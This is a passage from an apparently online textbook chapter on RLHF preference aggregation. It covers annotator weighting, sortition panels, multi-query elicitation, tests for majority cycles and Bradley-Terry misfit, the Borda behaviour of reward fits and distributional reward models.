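| by population share | 40%, 35%, 25% | 40% | 75% | B > C > A | B > C > A |

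Each response wins a majority vote under at least one scheme, although every annotator gives the same honest answers throughout.

Weighting per comparison makes C the winner because a fifth of the annotators supply 60% of the data. Stanford's *Whose?*, another chapter of the online textbook, explains why such imbalances are rarely harmless. Its example is an AI assistant that learns from academics' reviews of each other's papers. Senior researchers with light teaching loads write more and longer reviews than junior colleagues who work late at night, and native speakers of English write faster than others. A system that counts every review equally gives senior researchers more influence because they have more time, even if their judgment is no better. It then serves them best, so they use it more and supply still more data. The chapter illustrates this loop with simulations, not measurements,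 but the mechanism applies wherever a developer learns from its own users.

To give each annotator equal weight, the developer divides the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator made. An annotator who made two comparisons then counts as much as one who made two hundred, which makes the estimate noisier. A group that the developer over-recruited still has disproportionate influence.

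Weighting per group protects small groups, but the result depends on where the developer draws the boundaries. Splitting group 1 into three age bands gives it three of five equal votes, and A then beats B by 60 to 40. With the original three groups, if group 3 has only one annotator, that person's careless click gets a third of the total weight. A developer mainly concerned that some group will be badly served can use a different aggregation procedure that trains directly for the worst-served group.

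Weighting groups by population share avoids both difficulties when the groups are large and the shares are known. The developer must still specify which population it means, because the groups' shares differ among a chatbot's users, the citizens of one country and everyone the chatbot's answers might affect.

### Reweighting a skewed sample

Each group's weight is its population share divided by its share of the annotators:

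- Group 1: 40 / 55 = 0.73
- Group 2: 35 / 25 = 1.4
- Group 3: 25 / 20 = 1.25

During training, the developer multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by ω = w / N, where w is the weight of the annotator's group and N is the number of comparisons the annotator made. The developer then divides the total by the sum of these multipliers to keep the scale of the loss the same.

Support for A over B falls from 55% to 40%, so B becomes the Condorcet winner. It beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. C also overtakes A, because groups 2 and 3 both prefer it and now make up 60% of the total. The Borda scores change accordingly:

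- A: (0.40 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.40, down from 0.55
- B: (0.60 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.675, up from 0.625
- C: (0.60 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.425, up from 0.325

The Borda order changes from B > A > C to B > C > A. Majority rule and Borda gave different winners in the original case, but here they give the same one. In this version, the original difference between the two rules would have been partly an effect of recruiting too many people from group 1.

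Weighting has a statistical price, because the answers of a few heavily weighted people add more noise. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many equally weighted annotators would give the same precision:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 100 annotators, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 55 × 0.73² + 25 × 1.4² + 20 × 1.25², or about 109. The effective number of annotators is 10,000 / 109, or about 91, so correcting this sample loses as much information as removing nine annotators. The loss is far larger when the sample is more lopsided. If a developer has 80 annotators from group 1 and 10 from each of the other groups, and gives each group equal weight, the effective number is about 42.

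The formula assumes that answers vary about as much within one group as within another. In the fasting case, answers don't vary within groups, so one annotator from each would be enough. Members of real groups disagree with each other, as the earlier evidence on toxicity ratings showed, so the loss does occur. A developer can avoid it by recruiting annotators in the right proportions from the start, which makes weights unnecessary. Stanford's textbook recommends this approach, called stratified sampling, though it may mean passing over comparisons that would have taught the model more.

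Neither method is straightforward when people belong to several groups at once. Suppose half of a population are women and half are over 50. A panel of 50 younger women and 50 older men matches both figures but contains no older women. To prevent this, the developer needs to know how many people fall into each combination of sex and age, but published statistics often give only one attribute at a time.

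In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the missing group sizes by multiplying the separate shares, as if age, education, religion and ethnicity were independent, and had a language model remove implausible combinations. They acknowledge that this does not give the true sizes. They then had language models imitate members of each group and compared the pooled answers with real surveys from 131 countries. Weighting groups equally matched the real answers slightly better than weighting them by population. For one model, the distances were 0.268 and 0.275, where 0 is a perfect match. This result does not justify weighting real annotators equally by group, because the imitations were less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave the most influence to the worst estimates.

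### Does a representative panel change the model?

To test weighting on real people, researchers need preference data that records who the annotators are, and few public datasets include this information. PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, is an exception. Its annotators, who came from several countries, talked with language models, scored candidate responses at each turn and filled in a survey about themselves.

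In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test a method they call DemPO. It borrows from sortition, the lottery with quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose their members. The researchers set quotas for US adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category had to come within a tenth of its target. Many panels can meet such quotas, so the lottery maximises the lowest chance of selection that any annotator has, then the next lowest, and so on. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members, drawn from 1,394 annotators with usable data.

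The researchers used the lottery in two ways. The *Hard Panel* method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The *Soft Panel* method uses everyone's comparisons and weights each annotator by their chance of selection. Both average the loss over each annotator's comparisons before weighting, so people who label more comparisons don't get extra influence. The Hard Panel's expected loss equals the Soft Panel's loss. If annotator i has average loss Lᵢ and a chance sᵢ of joining a panel of k people, the expected loss of a random panel is the sum of sᵢLᵢ divided by k. Since the chances add up to k, this is the Soft Panel's weighted average.

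The researchers compared models trained on these two panels with three baselines: a model trained on all the data without weights, one trained on a subset labelled in PRISM as representative of the United States, and one with no preference training. The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour, which came from a separate project where about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, in shuffled order. A model earned 4 points for each first place and 0 for each last place.

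| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Average points (8-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model did so 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

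Sana and colleagues conclude that representative data moves a model towards the public's values. The Soft Panel's small advantage is reasonable evidence for that, although the Soft Panel model also differs from the unweighted one in equalising weight per person. The Hard Panel's much larger lead is hard to attribute to representation. If representation were the cause, the Soft Panel should have gained about as much, because it has the same target and ten times the data.

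Repetition is another possible cause. Every model received the same number of training steps, which meant two passes over the full dataset but about 20 over the Hard Panel's data and 12 over the US subset's, and the models ranked in that order. The researchers noticed that the two small datasets changed their models more, and retrained both with fewer steps to compensate. The ranking held, but the Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times. The published comparison does not include a model trained in the same way on data from 145 annotators chosen without quotas, which would help to separate the two explanations. It also uses only one draw of the panel, so its intervals do not include the variation between possible draws.

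The panel may also not reflect American views, because only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, while 27 did so from the United Kingdom. A British annotator can fill an American quota for age, religion and education without sharing American views on issues such as guns or health care. The researchers accept that demographic quotas are an imperfect stand-in for values.

### How many questions to ask each person

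Weights determine how much each answer counts, but some facts about a population can't be learned from one answer per person. Suppose annotators must choose between responses A and B and can't declare a tie. In one population, everybody is indifferent and picks at random. In another, half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. If each person answers once, both populations split 50–50, and no amount of additional data of this kind will distinguish them.

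Now suppose each person answers twice and doesn't just repeat the first answer from memory. An indifferent person has a 25% chance (one half times one half) of picking A both times, while a person with a firm preference always gives the same answer.

| Population | A twice | One of each | B twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half firmly for A, half firmly for B | 50% | 0% | 50% |

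The difference matters to anyone who cares about more than the average. A developer can choose either response for the indifferent population and upset nobody, but either choice disappoints half of the divided population, so a compromise or a mixture might be better. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's values ranks the first response higher. For one person from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3.

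In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what can be learned from a given number of comparisons per person. As in Dai and Fleisig's model, an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum, θ · φ, where φ lists the response's features and θ lists the annotator's weights. The annotator always picks the response with the higher reward.

One comparison per person is enough to find the average annotator. Let q be the difference between the features of the two responses, which the developer picks in a random direction, and let Q(q) be the fraction of people who prefer the first. For any one annotator, the average of the directions they say yes to points along their own θ, because everything at right angles to it cancels out. Averaging over people gives

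average θ = (1/c) · average of Q(q) · q,

where c depends only on the number of features (with two features, it is 1/π). The average θ gives the average reward of every response, so the developer can pick the response with the highest.

Collecting one answer from each annotator doesn't show how far people differ. Two annotators with exactly opposite preferences cast one vote each way on any question, so single answers don't show how many such pairs there are or what they disagree about. In one hypothetical town, half the residents want direct responses, half want cautious ones, and nobody cares about length. In a second town, half want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about directness. Both towns split evenly between a direct, long response and a cautious, short one, and also between a direct, short response and a cautious, long one. But if the same residents answer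 both questions, everyone in the first town picks either the direct response twice or the cautious one twice, while everyone in the second picks one of each. To avoid dividing people, a developer should aim for moderate directness in the first town and moderate length in the second.

Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotators. One answer from each person gives the average of every quantity that changes sign when an annotator is replaced by someone with the opposite preferences. The remaining quantities are sums of products of two such quantities, and two answers from the same person give the average of each product. Recovering finer details of the distribution this way takes more annotators than estimating its average.

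A single question can also be enough if it asks about strength of preference. If annotators say yes only when they *strongly* prefer the first response, opposite views no longer cancel out, because people with a mild preference for either response say no. Ge and colleagues showed that one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences for almost any threshold of "strongly".

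These results depend on strong conditions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the developer must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Every annotator's θ must also have length 1, which assumes a common scale of feeling on which nobody cares more than anyone else overall. Developers cannot check that assumption in practice.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that it is impossible to learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. For example, if a quarter of annotators choose A over B 95% of the time and the rest choose A 35% of the time, the pooled preference is 50–50, just as if everyone were indifferent. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group's reward gap is 2.94 in favour of A and the second's is 0.62 in favour of B, so the average reward favours A by 0.27.

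Other researchers reach similar conclusions about richer questions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises current methods for relying on two-way comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, the paper finds the same limit on single comparisons when annotators answer with Bradley-Terry randomness, and finds that two comparisons per person remove it under mild conditions. Its subtitle calls "ternary" preferences a necessity, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the first paper's recommendation as ternary or otherwise richer feedback. Halpern and colleagues also report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that asking people for the best of three responses identifies their preferences almost completely, again under conditions on how preferences are structured. Best-of-three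 questions also record first choices, which proportional policies need.

A forced choice can also hide indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split in the data reflects lasting differences between people, ties that annotators could not report, or both. Letting annotators report ties addresses this problem during data collection. Response times may also help, since they carry information about how strongly people feel.

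All of this requires the developer to know which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically leave out annotator identifiers, and without them a developer cannot give each person equal weight or link one person's answers. A random code in place of a name is enough for both. Weighting by group also requires personal details such as age or religion, which the developer then has to protect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can bring substantial improvements.

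Asking people the same question twice uses up part of the budget. When people hold firm, opposing preferences, a person's second answer adds nothing to the estimate of the pooled preference, so two answers each from 500 people give no more precise an estimate than one answer each. A developer who needs both a precise average and a measure of division can ask most annotators once and a random subset twice.

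## Check whether the pooled judgments can be ranked

Once a developer has chosen its annotators and their weights, it can compute a table of pooled preferences like the one for the fasting case. Bradley-Terry rewards may not be able to reproduce the percentages in that table. Worse, the majorities may form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. The developer can check for both problems before training a reward model.

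### The loop test

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a pooled preference p, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between two rewards. Around a loop of three responses, these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore also add up to zero. If they don't, no Bradley-Terry reward fits all three pooled preferences exactly.

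In the fasting case, 55% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 45% prefer C to A. The log-odds are 0.20, 1.39 and −0.20, which add up to 1.39, so the case fails the test. Reweighting the groups to 40/35/25, as in the previous section, lowers the sum to 1.10, which still fails.

If annotators judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.63 for A, 0.84 for B and 0 for C. They give these predictions:

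| | Pooled preference | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 45% |
| B over C | 80% | 70% |
| C over A | 45% | 35% |

Going around the loop in one direction, each of the reward model's predictions is 10 points too low. This error reverses the majority preference on the first pair, so the reward model ranks B first, as the Borda score does.

With more than three responses, the developer runs the test on every triple, which means 84 tests for nine responses. If every triple passes, a perfect reward exists. The developer can give A a reward of 0 and every other response a reward equal to its log-odds against A. Any two other responses form a triple with A, and because that triple's sum is zero, the gap between their rewards matches their log-odds.

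The earlier cycle fails by more. Its three equal groups produce two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Each response has an average win rate of one half, so the best-fitting reward is the same for all three and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted the two-thirds majorities would have a loss of 0.637. The difference, called the excess loss, is 0.057 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Even with an excess loss this small, the reward model has learned nothing about which response people prefer.

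### A poor fit is not always a cycle

A majority cycle always fails the loop test, because its three log-odds have the same sign and can't cancel. But Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that preferences can fail the test without containing a cycle, and the fasting case is an example.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Loop sum | Majority cycle? | Excess loss |
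|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Bradley-Terry fit | 67% | 67% | 20% | 0 | No | 0 |
| Fasting case | 55% | 80% | 45% | 1.39 | No | 0.023 |
| Three equal groups | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.08 | Yes | 0.057 |

The developer has to look at the majorities themselves to tell whether there is a cycle, because the size of the loop sum doesn't show it. If each majority in a cycle is only 51%, the sum is 0.12 and the excess loss is 0.0002, far below the figures for the fasting case.

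Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, required only that the response a majority prefers has the higher reward, by any amount, which is a weaker condition than a Bradley-Terry fit. They proved that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

No such reward can exist if the pooled judgments contain a cycle, as the proof for majority rule showed. If there is no cycle, one response beats all the others. You can find it by starting with any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current one. This search has to end, because returning to an earlier response would complete a cycle. Ranking the response where it ends first, removing it, and repeating the search with the rest gives the full ranking.

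Checking triples is enough here too, because three of the options in a longer cycle always form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

### How common cycles should be in theory

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixes of these rankings in a population produce a cycle, if every mix is equally likely.

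For longer lists they assumed that each annotator draws a ranking from the Luce model. In this model every response has a positive weight. The annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits and there are at least three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

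1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

The exponential arises because separate triples of responses each have an independent chance of forming a cycle. With three annotators and equal weights, every ranking is equally likely, and 12 of the 216 combinations of their rankings of a triple produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, so the chance that none of the ten forms a cycle is (17/18)^10, or 56%. With 300 responses it is 0.3%. The other triples can only add cycles, so the chance that the full list has none is no higher than these figures.

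In this theorem, the number of responses grows while the number of annotators stays fixed. Later papers describe the theorem differently. Dong and colleagues mistakenly write that cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. Xiao and colleagues correctly say that the number of responses grows, but they call the rate polynomial, not exponential.

In the Luce model, a randomly chosen person prefers a response with weight λ to one with weight λ′ with probability λ / (λ + λ′), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with r = log λ. So the population the panel is drawn from passes the loop test exactly, and if no two weights are equal, its majorities contain no cycle. The panel's cycles appear because a long list contains many responses with nearly equal weights, and a small panel's majority on such a pair often differs from the population's. For a fixed list with unequal weights,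 adding annotators makes the cycles disappear.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. Their theorem only weakly supports this, because the cycles in it come from small samples rather than from values that no reward could reconcile. The model also leaves out groups with different values. Such groups can produce cycles that persist however many annotators the developer hires, as the three equal groups do. Finally, the model assumes long lists of responses, but the researchers acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few.

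### What coarse model features hide

A reward model first turns each response into model features, a list of numbers that describe it, and then computes the reward from those numbers. Two responses with identical features must get the same reward, so the features determine which disagreements the reward model can represent.

Dong and colleagues proved that the excess loss of any such reward splits exactly into two terms:

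excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

Here p is the pooled preference for a pair, and p̃ is the average of p over all pairs with the same features. KL measures the distance between two probabilities for the same comparison. The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the information lost by representing pairs only by their features. The second, the *agreement cost*, is the error that remains because the reward doesn't match even these averaged preferences.

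Their example uses the symmetric two-thirds cycle and two yes-or-no features. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. If the reward model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish A from C. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and C wins one third, so the average is 50%. A against C is also 50%, so p̃ has no cycle and the whole excess loss of 0.057 is embedding loss. If the reward model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses, and the whole 0.057 is agreement cost. Using only the first feature therefore hides the cycle without reducing the total excess loss.

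The researchers also proved a lower bound on each term. The embedding loss is at least twice the average squared difference between p and p̃. For the agreement cost, they count a triple as a cycle only if each of its majorities is at least 50% plus some margin δ. Then

agreement cost ≥ ½ · ℓ² · P̄, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

P̄ is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form such a cycle, with each cycle weighted by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs. The bound follows from the loop test. Each log-odds in the cycle is at least ℓ, so the loop sum is at least 3ℓ. The rewards cancel in that sum, so the reward model's errors on the three pairs must add up to the whole sum. For the symmetric cycle, the lower bound is about 0.018 and the actual value is 0.057.

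As the features become more detailed, the embedding loss tends to fall and more cycles can become visible. Dong and colleagues infer that a reward model's features can be too rich as well as too poor, but they prove only that a lower limit on P̄ can't fall as detail increases, not that P̄ itself rises. The limit also applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than p̃. This excludes the best-fitting reward in the fasting case, which predicts that 65% prefer A to C when only 55% do.

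Extra detail also can't worsen the best possible fit. The researchers assume that richer features keep every distinction that poorer ones make, so a reward model with the richer features can compute every reward that was available before. Its lowest achievable loss on the population's preferences therefore can't be higher. If the total loss does rise, there must be another cause, such as incomplete training or overfitting to a small sample.

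Their experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot conversations). The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and used pretrained language models to compute features of each item. They then varied the number of features and fitted one score to each set of items that the features couldn't distinguish. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features increased, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

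The two terms move as the decomposition would lead us to expect. The minimum in the middle is weaker evidence against rich features, because in the DPO version the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each set of items, so the rewards were not the best available at each level of detail. A rising agreement cost also doesn't show that majority preferences among the jokes or sushi form cycles, because a poor Bradley-Terry fit raises it too.

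### How often cycles occur in real data

The most useful measurements of people's rankings come from outside AI. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes a collection of elections that includes sports results and rankings of cities as well as votes. Of these elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. In another 8%, some option lost to none of the others but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, so the majorities must contain a cycle. The share with cycles could be higher, since an election can have a clear winner and a cycle among the lower-ranked options. Even so, 6% is far from the near-certainty in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

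There seems to be no published rate for human judgments of chatbot responses, and the way developers collect data makes one hard to obtain. Xiao and colleagues note that usually at most one person labels each comparison. Every pooled preference is then 0% or 100%, so its log-odds are infinite and the loop test doesn't work. Counting cycles among single labels doesn't help much either. If a different random annotator judges each pair in the fasting case, the three labels form a cycle 25% of the time even though the population has no cycle, compared with 33% for the population with the symmetric cycle.

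Some datasets contain artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses them to test whether a more flexible preference model can learn cyclic preferences. In its triples, the criterion changes from pair to pair, so A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. These triples show one way a cycle can arise, but not how often it does.

Researchers have measured cycles more directly in AI judges, which developers often use in place of human annotators. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which four language models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed cycles. Because eight summaries make 56 triples, even these low rates left between 33% and 50% of the documents with at least one cycle. On the worst document, one judge produced cycles in 30.4% of triples, more than the 25%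 expected from tossing a coin for each pair. A low average over all triples can therefore hide prompts where the judgments barely support a ranking.

On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These aren't directly comparable with the summary figures, because *LFQA-HP-1M* excludes some triples as untestable, which raises the rate. For example, if a judge prefers B to both A and C, there can be no cycle however the judge ranks A and C.

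All these judges are much weaker than the best models of 2026. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that weaker judges produce more cycles, so current ones may produce fewer. The results also come from single judges contradicting themselves rather than groups of people disagreeing, so they are a reason to test AI-generated labels but don't show how often human majorities form cycles.

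### False cycles

Suppose a different set of annotators judges each pair in the fasting case. With 101 annotators per pair, the sampled majorities form a cycle about 13% of the time, usually because A narrowly beats B in one sample and narrowly loses to C in another, although 55% of the population prefer A to each. With 1,001 annotators per pair, the chance of a cycle falls below 0.1%.

Asking the same people about all three pairs is cheaper, and in the fasting case it removes false cycles altogether. Only group 1 prefers A to either alternative, so in any one sample A wins both of its comparisons or loses both. Real annotators are less consistent, but their errors still partly cancel when they judge every pair.

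Adding annotators doesn't remove false cycles when people are indifferent between the options. If every majority is effectively a coin toss, the three pairwise majorities in a triple have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of triples will appear cyclic however large the sample is. This is a good reason to set a margin δ, as Dong and colleagues do, and to ignore cycles that depend on a majority of 50.5%.

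The loop sum needs less data. With n separate annotators for each pair, its standard error is approximately

√(sum of 1 / (n · p(1 − p)) over the three pairs).

In the fasting case with n = 100, this is 0.38. The sum of 1.39 is 3.7 times as large, so 100 annotators per pair are enough to reject the Bradley-Terry model, but not to be sure whether A or B has the majority. If the annotators are unanimous on a pair, adding half a vote to each side keeps the log-odds finite.

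### Running the check

Most training comparisons have a single label, so the developer needs a separate audit set, which could consist of a few hundred prompts with several responses each. The check then has four steps:

1. Have the same annotators judge every pair of responses to a prompt, and compute the pooled preferences with the weights chosen earlier.
2. Compute the loop sum for every triple. To estimate its uncertainty, draw annotators at random with replacement, keep all of each person's answers together, and recompute the sum many times.
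3. Count the triples in which all three majorities exceed the margin and form a cycle. Report the share of prompts with at least one cycle as well as the share of triples.
4. Simulate answers from the fitted Bradley-Terry model with the same number of annotators per pair, and count the cycles in the same way. These are all false, so only a clear excess in the real data is evidence of genuine cycles.

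The audit's result can change during training. Dong and colleagues show that when a policy shifts towards high-reward responses, the share of cyclic triples among its responses may rise or fall. In their synthetic test, the total excess loss increased over ten rounds of retraining. Developers who collect new comparisons from an updated policy should therefore repeat the audit.

If the loop sums are far from zero but there are no cycles, there is a ranking that agrees with every majority, and the developer may still be able to find a single reward that follows it. If a cycle remains after the check, the next step is to find its cause.

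Some cycles come from careless or inconsistent answers. The developer can check whether individual annotators contradict themselves, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using annotators' inconsistency to diagnose whether recorded preferences are valid. Other cycles arise because annotators judge different pairs by different standards. Asking about accuracy, helpfulness and caution separately would reveal this.

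Deleting the labels that create cycles is riskier. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles and contradict a reward model trained on human-verified data. Its combination of people and AI reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. But a reward model never produces a cycle, so this filter can't be used to identify a genuine one. The same researchers say that cycles are more common where questions are subjective, which is also where they are most likely to reflect real disagreement. Removing cycles also doesn't necessarily improve a ranking. In the experiment with AI judges and summaries, it didn't bring the rankings closer to human ratings.

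When the cause is a division between groups, the developer can model the groups separately. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) demonstrates this on the preferences of language models. A language model's pooled choices can form a cycle even if each choice follows one of several consistent rankings, and a statistical model that allows for several rankings can recover those rankings. With human annotators, this would again require annotator identifiers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead models the cyclic part of the preferences alongside the part that a ranking can capture.

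A developer who still wants one reward has to overrule at least one majority in every cycle. The developer should choose which one by a stated rule, such as discarding the narrowest majority, because otherwise the outcome depends on how often each pair happened to appear in the data. The developer can instead give up the single ranking and have the policy choose among the responses by lottery.

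## Fit one reward to everyone

Most developers who want a single reward fit the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons at once. This method applies a voting rule that they didn't choose, and small changes to the labels or the reward model change which rule it applies.

### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Suppose the reward model can give each response any reward, annotators judge every pair equally often, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. At the best-fitting rewards, no small change to a single reward can lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For response y, this condition is

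sum over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)] = 0,

where z runs over the other responses and p(y, z) is the pooled preference for y over z. The term σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the model's prediction of that preference. The model can be wrong about every pair, but its errors for y must cancel. The average win rate it predicts for y therefore equals the true one, which is y's Borda score.

In the fasting case, the best-fitting rewards predict that 45% prefer A to B and 65% prefer A to C. The correct figure is 55% for both comparisons, which the predictions match only on average.

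A higher Borda score also means a higher reward. To see why, count each response's comparison with itself as a tie, which adds the same half-win to every total and gives all responses the same opponents. A response with reward t then has a predicted average win rate of

f(t) = average over all z of σ(t − r(z)).

This function rises with t, so the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. The fit ranks B > A > C, although 55% of annotators put A first.

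Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of average win rates back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF, with a small penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty there may be no best fit, because the reward of a response that wins every comparison can grow without limit.

Training the policy magnifies B's lead. If the three responses start out equally likely, the policy gives A 36%, B 45% and C 19% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, B gets 89% and A gets 11%.

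The result also depends on which pairs annotators see. If the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from the model's own output, B ranks above A only while C makes up more than a sixth of that output. If the model refuses less often, the reward model would rank A first, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

### Broad acceptability and blandness

The Borda score depends only on a response's average position in annotators' rankings. How strongly annotators feel about a response matters only if it changes their rankings, so a response that everyone ranks fairly high scores well.

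This can severely handicap a distinctive response. Suppose a prompt has eleven candidate responses. One is the favourite of 75% of annotators and the last choice of the rest, so its Borda score is 0.75. Another is everybody's third choice and scores 0.80. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the second response a higher reward, even though no annotator ranks it first.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the user asks. When a chatbot gives everyone the same answer on a contested moral issue, there is a good case for an answer that nobody finds intolerable. But when someone asks for a joke or a poem, an inoffensive response may not please anyone very much. The theorem doesn't show that trained models are bland, since a bland response gains only if the model generates it and annotators rank it fairly high.

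Borda's ranking can also differ from the ranking by average reward, which many people would consider the natural target. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two rankings match if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. Usually the distributions differ, because some responses divide people more than others.

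In their synthetic test, each response is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a response at exactly that number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values it at twice the number and the other half at zero, so the average value still equals the number. Response 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than response 0.7, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while response 0.7 wins 80%. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

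The problem can occur even when the majority and the average agree. In the fasting case, if everyone feels equally strongly about the choice between A and B, A has both the majority and the higher average reward, but the fit still ranks B first. A procedure that used strength of feeling would have its own risks, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

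### Give each response a range of rewards

Hidden context includes the criterion annotators apply, as well as who they are. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, combines one set of comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response with another in which they chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the criterion as an input, so it pools them as if they were votes by two groups.

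Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring y to y′ is

Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a grid of fixed reward values. A wide distribution signals that people judged the response by conflicting standards, and more data won't necessarily narrow it.

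The method detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data in HH-RLHF. With normal distributions, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness data alone, and 53% when it learned from both.

The researchers then tested whether this could make a reward model safer. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each with a safe and a harmful response. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

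| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Grid, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Grid, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

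The gain came from scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its estimated distribution, which penalises any response that does badly by some standard. When the researchers used the mean instead, both versions did worse than the standard model. The test covers the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with them.

The 1st percentile is an extreme way to combine people's views. It suits conflicts between helpfulness and safety, where one serious objection should count for a lot. For differences of taste, it would give small minorities a near-veto and worsen the tendency towards blandness. A developer can make more modest use of the distributions by finding responses that people disagree about and reading them before deciding what to do.

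### Let the majority label each pair

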